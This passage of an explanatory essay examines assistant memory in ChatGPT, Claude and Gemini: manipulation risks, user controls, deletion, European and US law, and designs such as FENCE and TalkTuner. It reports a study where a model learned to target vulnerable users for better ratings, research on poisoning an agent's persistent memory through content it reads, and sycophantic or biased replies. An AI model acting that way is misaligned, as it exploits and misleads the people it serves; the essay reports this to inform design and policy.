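A better test would change the memory and keep everything else the same. *CogManip* (2026), a test of how manipulative models are, already includes requests for emotional support and for advice about life choices. A tester could give an assistant one of these requests with Lena's file, then repeat it with the separation and the late nights removed from the file. If the assistant recommended paid coaching only when it had those two entries, the company would have reason to investigate, though the difference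 might be innocent. A tester who read only one of the replies would miss the difference.

### Advertisers and outsiders

Advertisers were interested in people's weak moments long before chatbots. *Online Manipulation* first discusses advertising aimed at vulnerable teenagers. Assistants could give advertisers more detailed personal information. Kuhn reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, expects a "personalisation loop" to make AI companions more convincing by drawing on users' past chats and their activity on Instagram and Facebook.

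A seller has some reason to keep quiet about using remembered details. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) describes a study in which people often failed to notice personalised advertisements inside a chatbot's replies. When the chatbot disclosed them, people trusted it less and found the advertisements more intrusive. But disclosure doesn't necessarily protect people from being persuaded. Matz and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the advertisements to suit particular personalities, and the tailoring seemed to work about as well as it did without that disclosure. A label such as "sponsored" also wouldn't tell Lena that the company used her file to decide when to make the coaching offer, which is what she most needs to know about it.

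A company could truthfully promise that advertisers never see users' memories while using those memories itself to choose which advertisements each user sees. Such a promise also wouldn't rule out letting advertisers pay to influence the assistant's advice. Users would need to ask about each of these practices separately.

Outsiders may be able to influence a user without the company's knowledge by getting false or slanted statements into her memory file. Some assistants act as agents, reading web pages and social media posts for the user. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) found that content an agent reads during routine tasks can corrupt its persistent memory and later affect its recommendations, opinions and summaries. The researchers ran their experiments on a private copy of a social network to avoid exposing real users, and reported the problem to OpenClaw and ClawHub, which provide agent software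 and add-ons for it.

A planted entry differs from an ordinary misleading post because the user may never see where it came from. If Lena had read a stranger's praise of a particular employer, she could have discounted it. If her assistant stores the praise and repeats it three weeks later as its own opinion, she has no reason to suspect that it came from a stranger. The software hides the source, though no one at the company intended it to. Some of the add-ons that choose what an agent reads can pass existing checks for malicious software, because nothing they do looks malicious in the usual sense. The researchers propose a filter that screens entries for bias before the agent relies on them.

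### Noticing that a user is at risk

Personal details can also help people. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 talked with people about conspiracy theories they believed. Their belief in these theories fell by about 21%, and the effect was still there two months later. Yazan and colleagues note that every conversation was personalised, so the experiment can't show how much the personalisation contributed. But it does show that a model can address someone's own beliefs to correct them, whereas the assistants in the previous section tended to agree with users.

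Memory might be most useful for noticing that someone is in trouble. One message about a bad night means little, because many people sleep badly now and then. Suppose that 1% of users are at serious risk, and that a worrying sign appears in a given week for 80% of them and for 5% of everyone else. If an assistant without memory sees the sign once, the chance that the user is at risk is

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 14%

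If an assistant with memory sees the sign in two separate weeks, the chance rises to

(0.01 × 0.80²) / (0.01 × 0.80² + 0.99 × 0.05²) ≈ 72%

These figures are invented, and the second calculation treats the two weeks as independent. They aren't, because someone who sleeps badly for a harmless reason this week will probably do so next week too. The real gain would therefore be smaller, but a record over time should still help to distinguish one bad night from a month of bad sleep.

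There is less evidence that current assistants can use remembered details well to influence users. *PRAGMA* (Yu, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems could use long conversation histories to guide people whose circumstances had changed or who were mistaken about something. The systems had trouble both finding the relevant conversations and using them. This makes them less useful for protecting people, but it also suggests that they might be equally poor at exploiting a long history.

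In the study by Williams and colleagues, the model learned to identify the vulnerable 2% of users from small cues in the text. It used those cues to select whom to harm because doing so earned better ratings. The result is also somewhat encouraging, because a model trained toward a different goal might use the same cues to recognize when to be more careful, although the researchers did not test this.

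An assistant that notices a pattern could say so openly. It might tell Lena that she has mentioned not sleeping in several conversations since the separation, and ask whether she has talked to a friend or a doctor about it. She would know which memories prompted the question and why the assistant was asking, and could reply that she was fine.

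## What users can see, change and erase today

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let Lena read at least part of what they have stored about her, correct it and delete things from it. The controls have similar names but often do different things, and the companies keep changing them. The table shows the controls that the companies' help pages described for personal accounts in 2026.

| Control | ChatGPT (October) | Claude (August and November) | Gemini (October, except as marked) |
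|---|---|---|---|
| Switch memory off | Yes; past chats stay | Pause (keeps entries) or reset (deletes them) | Yes |
| Hold an unremembered chat | Temporary chat | Incognito chat, or memory off for one chat | Temporary chat |
| View entries | Summary or list; sources under some replies | List of topics; links to past chats | Summary |
| Edit entries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delete entries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
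| Separate projects | Optional | Automatic | Notebooks (June); effect on general memory not stated |
| Export | Chats and "other relevant account data" | Chats and memories | Chats, uploads and custom assistants (April); memory summary not listed |

Companion apps offer some of the same controls. Replika has long shown users an editable list of facts it has stored about them, and Chiu and Foote (2026) report that some apps let users remove particular conversations from the chatbot's memory.

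### Similar switches with different effects

Suppose Lena turned off ChatGPT's memory for April, when she talked most about her separation, and turned it back on in May. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may then create memories from any chats still in her history, including those from April. Anthropic says that if she had paused Claude's memory instead, it would not have added the April conversations when she turned it back on.

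A private chat can keep new information out of memory, keep old memories out of the chat, or both. ChatGPT's temporary chats never add to memory, but they can draw on it unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before starting. Claude's incognito chats neither add to memory nor draw on it, although Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* notes that Claude can still see the user's stated preferences. A chat that doesn't draw on memory is probably the easiest way for Lena to get an answer about migraines that isn't influenced by the entry about her supplement.

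Claude users can also turn memory off for a single chat and keep the chat in their history. But Claude can still find that chat when it searches old conversations, so what Lena says there may come up in later chats. Anthropic keeps incognito chats on its servers for at least 30 days, and Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, during which human reviewers may read them for safety reasons.

Users can't always see everything an assistant remembers or when it uses those memories. Anthropic lists everything Claude remembers under "Topics", but ChatGPT's summary can leave out details that ChatGPT still uses. ChatGPT sometimes shows the sources it used below a reply, but OpenAI says these may not include every factor. Gemini has had a similar label for saved information, and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* warns that it sometimes appears by mistake. Users therefore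 can't tell for certain from these labels whether memory influenced a reply.

Separate projects can prevent some information from one area of a user's life from affecting replies about another. Claude gives each project its own memory. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to choose "project-only memory" for a new project, and OpenAI says chats in that project then can't refer to conversations outside it. If Lena kept her job search in such a project, her plan to resign couldn't affect a reply about pasta elsewhere. Gemini's notebooks keep a project's sources and conversations together, but Google's *Create and use notebooks in Gemini Apps* doesn't specify whether Gemini's general memory can use them.

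An export gives users a copy of their data to read, but it may not include the memory file. Google's *Download your Gemini Apps data* lists chats and uploads but doesn't mention the memory summary. OpenAI says that uploading a ChatGPT export to a second ChatGPT account doesn't transfer the memories, so the import tools described earlier are better suited to moving between accounts.

### What happens when Lena deletes the entry

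Lena and her partner are back together, and she wants ChatGPT to forget the separation. She opens the older list of saved memories and deletes the entry "Lena separated from her partner in March". ChatGPT will no longer use that entry, but the same fact exists in other places.

Lena first mentioned her separation in a chat about a lease. That chat remains, and ChatGPT can find the separation there again if it has permission to refer to past conversations. Later chats still in her history may also contain it, for example where ChatGPT wrote something like "now that you're living alone". OpenAI advises anyone removing a piece of information to check the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. If twelve chats mention the separation and Lena has a 95% chance of spotting each one, her chance of finding them all is 0.95¹², or about 54%.

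The newer memory summary has a "Don't mention this again" option, which makes ChatGPT refer to the information less but leaves the source in place. OpenAI doesn't explain whether the separation could still affect which flats ChatGPT recommends. If it could, Lena would be worse off in one respect, because she would lose the remark that showed her ChatGPT was using the memory.

"Delete and turn off memory" is more drastic, but it also leaves her past chats in place. If she later turned memory back on without deleting those chats, ChatGPT could recreate what she had removed.

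Claude's entries also remain after the user deletes the conversation they came from. This is a recent change. Under Anthropic's earlier system, which some organisations still use, deleting a conversation also removes it from Claude's summary of the user. Someone who learned the old rule could delete the lease conversation today and wrongly believe that this also erased the separation from Claude's memory.

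Gemini users have to delete a chat to stop Gemini from using it to personalise replies. If the information came from an email, Google tells users to delete both the email and all the chats that contain the information. Changes in a connected app such as Gmail may take days to affect Gemini's replies.

It is unclear whether deleting a fact also removes what the software inferred from it, and the companies' memory pages don't promise that it does. Suppose ChatGPT had also stored that Lena wants a one-bedroom flat and has only one income to pay for it. These would be separate memories, and anyone reading them could guess that she had separated. OpenAI says the summary may omit details derived from sources it doesn't display individually, so Lena might not see these memories.

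The companies also keep some deleted material for a time. OpenAI may hold logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* gives the same period for deleted chats, except those it has already separated from the user's identity or must keep for security or legal reasons. The legal exception applied in 2025, when a US court hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted. Once human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it, though it first disconnects the chat from the user's account. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's memory page mentions backup copies.

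Lena can stop OpenAI from training on her chats by turning off "Improve the model for everyone", and Google and Anthropic don't train on temporary or incognito chats. These choices only affect future training. If OpenAI has already trained a model on the lease conversation, deleting the conversation doesn't change that model, and OpenAI doesn't offer users a way to remove their chats from it. But training poses a much smaller practical risk to Lena than a memory entry does, since it doesn't create a file about her.

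### What users know about their files

There is little research on how many people understand all this. Chiu and Foote interviewed 15 users of companion apps, aged 18 to 44, in February and March 2025. Ten mainly used Replika. One participant assumed that there was probably a way to clear a chat, but that the provider would keep "a copy on their side of things". The participant seemed to be guessing, but that would describe ChatGPT well for up to a month after a deletion.

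Most of the 15 felt in control of what they told the chatbot, but much less sure that they could change or remove it later. They therefore took precautions before sharing anything, such as using false names (four did) or withholding photographs (several did). These precautions can limit the harm if hackers publish the conversations. They don't protect against the kinds of influence described in the previous section, because an assistant can tell that Lena is awake and unhappy at two in the morning without knowing her surname.

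Several participants worried more that the company would lose their conversations than that it had too much information about them. A complete export might help them, but a better delete button wouldn't. Other participants removed conversations to shape what the companion "knew" about them. The study had few participants, some of them recruited from a Replika forum, so it can't show how common these attitudes are among the hundreds of millions of people who use general assistants.

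In the chat logs that Dash and colleagues collected, 40 of the 65 users with memory entries had apparently never asked ChatGPT to save or change a memory. Some may have edited their memories on the settings page, though, which the logs wouldn't show.

Memory still seems to surprise people. In October 2026, more than two years after OpenAI launched the feature, a post on X claimed that ChatGPT was "secretly writing a psychological profile of every user". Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) traces the claim to the same study and points out that the study didn't show that users lacked controls. But controls are of little use to people who don't know that ChatGPT keeps memories about them.

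Companies could quite easily measure how well users know what an assistant has stored about them. They could ask a sample of users to list what they think is stored, show them their files, and count the entries they hadn't expected. Companies must already have data on how many people ever open the memory page, but they don't seem to publish it.

### Agreeing to an empty file

Many users never make a decision about memory. Anthropic switches it on by default for personal accounts, and PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Google did the same when it began introducing Gemini's memory in the United Kingdom on 29 April 2026. Someone who does consider the setting on her first day has to decide before the assistant has stored anything about her. She can imagine it remembering that she is vegetarian, but not the messages she will send it late at night in the weeks after she separates from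 her partner.

Even if Lena could predict each entry, she would struggle to predict what the entries reveal together. She can weigh each thing she tells the assistant, but the software can combine it with everything it already has. Her five entries make 10 pairs, and a file of 50 would make 1,225. Most pairs are uninteresting, but a recent separation and a habit of writing late at night together suggest loneliness, which she may never have mentioned.

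The memory feature can also change after a user accepts it. It has changed in both ChatGPT and Claude, so many people now have a different feature from the one they accepted.

Gaertner finds a similar problem in the notice that introduced ChatGPT's upgraded memory in April 2025: "Want to change what it knows about you? Just ask." He argues that the company was already assuming the app contained an account of who users were, which they hadn't written. The company was inviting them to edit this account, though they may never have decided they wanted one.

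Anthropic handles sensitive topics better. Claude shows the user a notice the first time it declines to save a memory because it concerns something like health or religion, and lets her opt in. Because this happens then rather than at sign-up, she has a real example to consider. If she accepts, Claude notifies her each time it saves something of this kind, and if she changes her mind, it removes the sensitive entries it has already saved. But Anthropic's list of examples doesn't include relationships, so Claude might well save a memory of Lena's separation without asking.

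### What European law adds

The GDPR, which has applied across the EU since 2018, requires consent to be specific, informed and given through a clear affirmative act. The EU's Court of Justice held in its 2019 Planet49 judgment that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent. The UK kept nearly the same rules after leaving the EU.

This could be a problem for Google, which lists consent as its legal basis for Gemini's Memory feature under both EU and UK law. If the feature was already on when British users got it, it is hard to see how they consented. Google may have asked them on a separate screen, in which case the default would matter less. A company can also rely on other grounds, such as needing the data to provide a service the user requested. But companies usually need explicit consent to use data about health, religion and the other special categories. These include Lena's migraines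 but not her separation by itself.

The GDPR also gives Lena rights over her file, whatever the settings page offers. She can ask for a copy of her personal data, which is how the participants in the study by Dash and colleagues got theirs. This right covers more than what she typed. In the 2017 Nowak case, the Court of Justice decided that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, an assistant's conclusion that Lena is lonely is her personal data.

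Correcting such a conclusion is harder than obtaining it. Lena can show that she and her partner are back together, but it is much less clear how she could prove that she isn't lonely. The GDPR lets people add a statement to incomplete data, so she could at least put her view on record. Google accepts requests to correct inaccurate personal data in Gemini's replies. That helps with a wrong reply, but the user would still have to find out which memory led to it.

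She can also demand erasure in some circumstances, for example if she withdraws consent and the company has no other legal ground for keeping the data. The company can refuse in some cases, such as when it needs the data for legal claims. The right also covers what the company infers about her, because inferences are personal data, but it is hard to enforce if the company never shows her the inference. It is still unsettled how far the right extends to a model trained on her chats.

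Portability, the right to receive data in a form that another company's software can read, is the narrowest of these rights. It covers data that a person has "provided" to a company. European regulators interpret this in their guidance to include data the company observed while the person used the service, but not data it derived from that data. Lena could therefore take her messages about insomnia and the times she sent them, but not necessarily the conclusion in her memory entry that she writes mostly after midnight because she cannot sleep. She may lose little, since a new assistant could draw the same conclusion from the messages. But she would not see what the old assistant had concluded unless she made a separate request for access.

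The EU's AI Act limits how companies can use such conclusions. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that cause such harm by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Companies that breach these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

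The Act covers systems that distort behaviour in effect as well as those designed to do so, so a company could not escape the ban simply by showing that it meant no harm. A ban on deliberate manipulation alone would not cover the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues produced in training, where nobody chose the victims.

The offer of half-price coaching at two in the morning would probably still be legal under this ban. Lena might regret buying it, but the price of a coaching plan is hardly significant harm. A recent separation also probably doesn't count as a "specific social or economic situation", since the Act's own examples are people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities. The ban would be much more likely to cover a system that used her sleeplessness to draw her into ruinous investments. It doesn't prevent a company from inferring that she is lonely and storing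 that inference. It applies to harmful uses, which she or a regulator would have to discover.

### Companion-chatbot laws in the United States

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Several other states have since passed similar laws. New York's law requires operators to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they aren't talking to a person. California's also requires a suicide-prevention procedure, adds protection for users the company knows are minors, and lets people injured by a violation sue.

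New York's law defines a companion partly by its memory. The system has to simulate a sustained relationship by retaining information from earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A company might therefore argue that the law doesn't cover a very warm chatbot with no memory. That would be odd, because warmth increased attachment more than memory did in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues. California's definition avoids this problem by covering chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across several interactions. It could well include general assistants such as ChatGPT.

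Neither law gives users a right to see, correct or delete what the chatbot has stored about them, and neither mentions inferred traits. Lena could be reminded that she is talking to software without learning that it had recorded her separation.

A Californian has to turn to the state's general privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, for that. Its definition of personal information expressly includes inferences used to build a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics or psychological trends. The state's attorney general concluded in a 2022 opinion that a company generally has to disclose such inferences when a person asks for her data, even if the company produced them itself. The right to deletion is narrower, because it covers only information the company collected from the person. In California, Lena could therefore make a company tell her it had marked her as lonely,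 but she might not be able to make it delete the label.

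## Memory controls that users would endorse on reflection

Settings and legal rights let Lena act on her wishes about memory, but those wishes sometimes conflict. At midnight she might want her assistant to remember everything she has told it about her manager, and the next morning she might want it all deleted. A control that always follows her latest wish could serve her badly. Anthropic and researchers at Google DeepMind have both suggested that what a person would endorse on reflection is a better guide.

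### Wanting something and wanting to want it

The idea of endorsing a desire on reflection owes much to a 1971 argument by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, which course notes from Pomona College set out. Frankfurt separates desires to do things from desires about those desires. A user who wants to open the app at midnight has a first-order desire. If she also wishes she didn't want to, she has a second-order desire. Frankfurt's example is a drug addict who hates his craving. When this man takes the drug, he does what he wants, yet he can sensibly say that the force moving him is not his own. Another addict has never asked whether he wants his craving to win. Frankfurt calls someone who never asks such questions a "wanton".

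Frankfurt cares most about which desire a person wants to act on. He imagines a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving to understand his patients better, but does not want to take the drug. Similarly, Lena might enjoy looking forward to her nightly conversations without wanting her bedtime to depend on them.

Endorsement on reflection requires more than approving of one's own desires. Frankfurt also describes a willing addict, who is delighted with his craving, and Lena could be just as delighted with her midnight habit because she hasn't noticed what it does to her sleep. For her approval to count, she would need to know what the assistant stores, how this changes its replies and who gains from it. She would need time for a bad mood to pass and for the effects to show. She would also need some freedom from the influence she is judging, so she shouldn't settle the question in a conversation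 with the assistant that remembers her.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, defines acceptable reliance as the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can simply supply it, but that changes if they have said they want to improve their own skills. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about them having other support too.

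Akbulut and colleagues at DeepMind apply the standard to disclosure. Because people's attitudes to what they have shared can change, the researchers recommend letting users easily find and redact earlier disclosures they no longer endorse. On this view, Lena's consent in January isn't enough to determine what the assistant may do with her words in June.

### Objections to the standard

An assistant that influences what Lena wants can also influence what she thinks of those wants. Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* argues that sycophancy changes the person who receives it. Suppose the assistant has agreed with Lena since March that her friends don't understand her. If she asks whether the nightly conversations are good for her, she may decide they are, because her friends don't understand her. The notes from Pomona College raise a similar difficulty for Frankfurt by asking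 whether it matters how the two levels of desire came to agree. An assistant could bring them into agreement by helping Lena use it less, or by talking her out of her doubts.

Nobody reflects free of all influence. Parents and friends shaped Lena's standards long before any software did. Reflection only has to exclude the influence being judged. She could spend two weeks without the assistant, read a list of what it had stored, talk to her sister and then decide. That would help, but a break doesn't remove beliefs she formed while using the assistant. Hackenburg and colleagues found that part of GPT-4o's influence on opinions remained after a month. And if Lena has become dependent, two weeks away may make her value the assistant more because she misses it.

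People also change their minds about what an assistant should remember. Lena might be happy for the assistant to store everything in January, object in April after the separation, and no longer care by September. A sensible response is to give more weight to the judgements she made when she was rested and well informed. This works fairly well when she decides one thing at midnight and another in the morning. It doesn't help when she was rested and well informed both times but her values changed in between.

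The desire about a desire isn't always the wiser one, either. Lena might wish she didn't want to talk at night only because she is ashamed of being lonely, and talking might do her more good than the shame does. She could also reflect on the shame, and then on that reflection, and Frankfurt's account gives no obvious reason to stop at the second level. In practice, she can stop when further reflection no longer changes her answer, though some people's answers never stop changing.

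Most users will never reflect on their memory files, so designers have to guess what controls they would endorse, and the guess can become paternalistic. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and it considers moralising disrespectful. *Emotional Reliance on AI*, by Cheong, Chen and colleagues, describes a 2025 workshop where thirteen researchers disagreed about features such as flattery and human-like manner. Some wanted designers to curb these features, while others wanted users to keep the choice.

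A designer who guesses what users would endorse on reflection can limit the paternalism by using the guess only to choose a default, making the default easy to change, and checking later whether users agree with it. But many people never change a default, so the designer still decides for them. Asking everyone about everything could be too much for some users. One disabled user interviewed for *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) expected fine-grained memory controls to "probably be overwhelming", and added that sometimes "the less I know, the better", but still wanted a way to make the assistant forget health symptoms. People can prefer, on reflection, to be asked only occasionally, which is a reason to save the questions for the entries that matter most.

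### Asking before saving

How much asking would burden users depends on which entries trigger a question. Dash and colleagues studied the memory entries of 65 ChatGPT users, who had about 32 each. About 7% of entries fell into the GDPR's special categories, so an assistant that asked only about those would have asked the average user two or three questions over months of use. Asking about inferences as well would add to that, but most entries recorded things users had said themselves. A handful of questions seems bearable, but if the assistant asked about all 32 entries, most of them preferences, people would learn to click "yes" without reading.

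A warning could also come before the user sends a message. Dash and colleagues built a prototype called Attribution Shield, which predicts what ChatGPT might save, warns of sensitive inferences and suggests another wording. More than 94% of the reworded messages avoided linking the sensitive information to the user. The researchers used semantic similarity to check that the rewordings kept their meaning, but a similar meaning doesn't guarantee an equally useful answer. If Lena left her separation out of a question about a lease, she might get advice meant for a couple.

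In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had told an assistant something and later wanted it to forget. The resulting 15 categories include some that legal lists of sensitive data tend to miss, such as loneliness, poor self-image and trouble at work. For example, people could be happy for an assistant to remember that they worked in tech, but not that they were job hunting while still employed.

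The researchers then built FENCE, a filter for an assistant's memory. The user chooses categories once, and a language model checks each message against them. If a message matches, the assistant can still use it in that conversation, but the whole conversation stays out of memory. By default, the conversation also disappears from the chat list after 24 hours. The user can extend this to three days or a week, or lift the protection from a particular conversation.

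In a trial with 15 people, 12 found FENCE's handling of memory easier to understand than an ordinary memory page. Ratings of trust and usability also rose, though mental effort didn't fall significantly. The ordinary page did badly because only three people found it without help, while seven asked the assistant to forget, which may or may not change what the software stores. Xu and colleagues report no loss of usefulness in the situations they tested. But each session lasted about an hour and used an invented scenario, so the trial didn't test whether people would later need something the assistant had failed to remember.

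The filter's mistakes would cause some of that loss. On a test set of 1,300 messages, the model built into FENCE missed about 18% of the category labels the researchers had assigned, and about a third of the labels it applied were wrong. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed about 6%, but its labels were wrong just as often. A single wrong label can keep a whole conversation out of memory, and one participant pointed out that some of his chats held months or years of unrelated material.

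### Rules for a later self

FENCE's rules also come closest to a tested way for users to bind themselves in advance. Some people in the survey had said more than they intended while distressed, short of sleep or drunk, and a trial participant described rambling to an assistant late at night while "half awake". A rule chosen beforehand, while calm, protects such people because they don't have to do anything at the time.

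However, a FENCE user can lift the protection whenever she likes. The protection therefore guards Lena against forgetting her rule but not against changing her mind at midnight. A stronger version would let her tighten a rule at once but make her wait until the next day to loosen it. Xu and colleagues argue that a user can usually add a missing memory later, whereas an unwanted one is harder to undo, and this supports the delay. The drawback is that Lena will sometimes be right to loosen a rule at midnight and have to wait anyway. She should therefore choose the delay herself, and it should never stop her from getting help in an emergency.

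Expiry dates remove memories without requiring the user to make a decision. One person interviewed by Guo and colleagues would have preferred the assistant not to keep a passing mood at all, but said that if it had to, "one week is enough". *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) describes a memory design that could apply such a limit. It keeps events, facts, social information and tasks in separate stores, records how each item got there, and logs whether it forgot an item because of age, low importance or high sensitivity.

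A less obvious drawback of expiry is that a one-week limit would erase the several-week record that could let an assistant tell one bad night from a month of bad sleep. Lena could choose to keep a tally of bad nights without what she said on them, although a tally is sensitive too.

### Keeping areas of life apart

Separate memories for work, health and relationships would stop some information from leaking from one to another, and ChatGPT and Claude already offer separate memories for projects. One disabled user in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* already divided contexts by hand and preferred this to letting the assistant connect them. Another liked starting afresh every time.

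Separating memories completely loses useful connections, since Lena's job may well be why she can't sleep. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a study of a companion agent, suggests a finer rule. A user could restrict what she said about a workplace problem to conversations about that problem, but let selected details of her schedule inform advice about sleep. When Lena asked about sleep, the assistant would know when her shifts start but not what she thinks of her manager.

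Such a rule needs software that removes the other entries before the model receives anything. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method, a set of written instructions, leaves the whole history in the model's input and only tells the model what to ignore. Instructions can also make a model too cautious. In one of their tests, a user who was sleeping badly complained about "that thing", and the assistant had a record of two likely causes, a delayed project and a lease renewal. The cautious version asked the user to identify the problem without suggesting either. Both AI judges preferred the ordinary reply, which mentioned both causes and asked which one the user meant.

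### A dashboard of inferred traits

Restricting memory entries doesn't stop a model from drawing conclusions about Lena during a conversation. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes TalkTuner, an interface that displays the model's conclusions about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status beside the chat.

To obtain them, the researchers added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the gender of this user is", to conversations with the open model LLaMa2Chat-13B. They recorded the model's activations at the end of that sentence and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on them:

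p = σ(x · θ)

Here x is the list of activations, θ is a list of weights learned from invented conversations, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. If p is 0.9 for "female", the dashboard shows 90% confidence that the user is a woman.

The user can also correct the model by pinning an attribute. The software then adds a steering vector to the activations, the method Kirk and colleagues used to vary warmth. In tests, this changed answers in the expected direction for 93% to 100% of questions, depending on the attribute. It also exposed some unpleasant behaviour. The model normally listed direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but when the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, its answer stated that no direct flights existed.

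Nineteen people tried TalkTuner, a dashboard that shows users what a chatbot has inferred about them and lets them change it, while asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the model correctly inferred their age, gender and education 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, it was right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Participants strongly wanted to see the dashboard (6.11 out of 7) and to use its controls (6.00), but five said seeing the inferences was uncomfortable. One woman got better answers after telling the model she was a man, and said this made her sad. Some participants worried that companies would use the inferences for targeted advertising.

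Most of the participants were students or researchers, and they used the dashboard for a single session. The tests still show that a model infers what its user is like from the conversation alone, and that these inferences change its answers. No memory page can reveal this. Lena could empty her file and still get advice based on the model's inference that she is poor.

Later work by other researchers turned the display round to show the model's own traits. Karny and Baez (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, built one for people designing their own chatbots and found that they misjudged 11 of 15 traits. The display increased their trust, which is good only if the display is right. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, then tested a live version with 246 people. It tracked six traits, including sycophancy,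 using the score

s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

where a is the model's activations just before it replies and v is the direction in those activations that corresponds to the trait. People who saw a display were better at predicting and judging the chatbot's behaviour (d of about 0.36), and less overconfident about it. The live display did better than a fixed one (d of about 0.32).

A sycophancy reading next to an answer about migraines could be useful to Lena. Karny and colleagues point out that a low reading would mislead people if the model were misbehaving, so they tested the scores on models instructed to show each trait at a given strength. The scores tracked the instructions closely. That is a good start, but it doesn't show whether the scores would also track an assistant that slowly becomes more agreeable over months without being instructed to.

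*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes an application called Latent Mirror that would apply the two approaches to long-term use. A user might ask why the assistant keeps recommending low-sodium recipes and shorter walks. The software would find the relevant conversations and the features inside the model associated with the pattern, and let her change them, perhaps permanently. Latent Mirror is so far only a proposal. Any such tool needs access to the model's activations, which the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would have to provide for those assistants.

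Users may value control more than transparency. In *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (2025), people gave an average trust rating of 4.46 to a robot coach that offered control but little transparency, and 4.10 to one that offered transparency but no control.

### Showing what memory did to a reply

Lena would also benefit from knowing which entries affected a particular answer. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* proposes linking each reply to the memories retrieved for it, and marking each memory as the user's own statement or the system's interpretation. This takes little effort, but a linked memory may not have affected the reply, because a model can receive an entry without using it.

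To measure how much a memory entry influences a reply, the software has to remove the entry and generate the reply again. Because replies vary from one attempt to the next, it needs several with the entry and several without. Testing k entries with r replies for each version takes (k + 1) × r replies, including those with nothing removed. With three replies per version, that is 18 for Lena's five entries and 153 for 50 entries. A company could do this for a sample of conversations but hardly for every message. The method also misses influence when entries overlap. Removing the entry about Lena's separation might change nothing if another entry mentions that she is looking for a one-bedroom flat on one income.

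A button could offer a second answer written without memory, which would require only one extra reply. If Lena asked about migraines, one answer would begin with her supplement and the other with preventive medicines, and she would learn more from comparing them than from a list of sources. She might still choose the answer that agrees with her, since people in experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated agreeable advice more highly. The software should also use a few safety facts, such as allergies, in both answers, so that a pasta recipe written without memory doesn't include prawns for someone allergic to them.

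### Reviews and limits on selling

Reading 32 entries at ten seconds each takes about five minutes, so a review every three months would be a small burden for a typical user. The assistant would have to offer the review, because few people in the FENCE trial found the memory page. The review could start with inferences and entries that have affected many replies, because people facing a long list will probably keep everything. Two participants in that trial expected reviewing and cleaning up to become a burden over time, which is a reason to combine reviews with expiry.

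None of this protects Lena if the company uses her file to sell to her. Namvarpour and colleagues include limits on manipulative monetisation among the safeguards researchers have proposed for companion apps. The easiest version to check would bar the software that chooses offers, prices and their timing from using memory entries or inferred traits. The rule has to cover timing because any software can detect that it is two in the morning. Users also shouldn't be able to waive the rule, since the company could ask them to do so at that hour. Companies would lose some revenue and might charge more for subscriptions. Users would miss a few offers they would have welcomed, but Lena could still ask about discounts on a sleep course.

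### A policy for Lena's five entries

| Entry | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Allergic to shellfish | Confirm once, keep until she changes it, and use whenever food comes up | Forgetting it could injure her |
| Believes a supplement cures her migraines | Ask first; save that she takes it separately from her belief that it works, and keep the assistant's correction with the belief | Advice on medicines needs the fact, while the belief can bias advice on migraines |
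| Separated in March | Ask first; use for housing and money; delete after three months unless she renews it | It may stop being true, and a seller could exploit it |
| Writes after midnight, when she cannot sleep | Don't save the habit; let notes on bad nights expire after a week unless she wants a sleep record | Part of it is an inference, and it reveals when she is vulnerable |
| Thinking of leaving her job | Keep it in a job-search project with her dated reasons; delay erasure requested at night | A leak could harm her career, and she may need the reasons later |

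A rule against storing health information would block an assistant from remembering a user's allergy as well as their migraines. Xu and colleagues use an allergy as an example of an exception, and suggest that users combine broad rules with specific permissions.

The supplement needs two memory entries because the current one mixes a fact with an opinion. The assistant should know what else Lena takes if she asks whether a new painkiller is safe for her, but it should answer from the medical evidence if she asks how people prevent migraines.

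Expiry limits how long the entry about Lena's separation can be wrong. If she renewed it in June and got back together with her partner in August, the assistant would treat her as single for about another month at most. Without an expiry date, it might do so for years.

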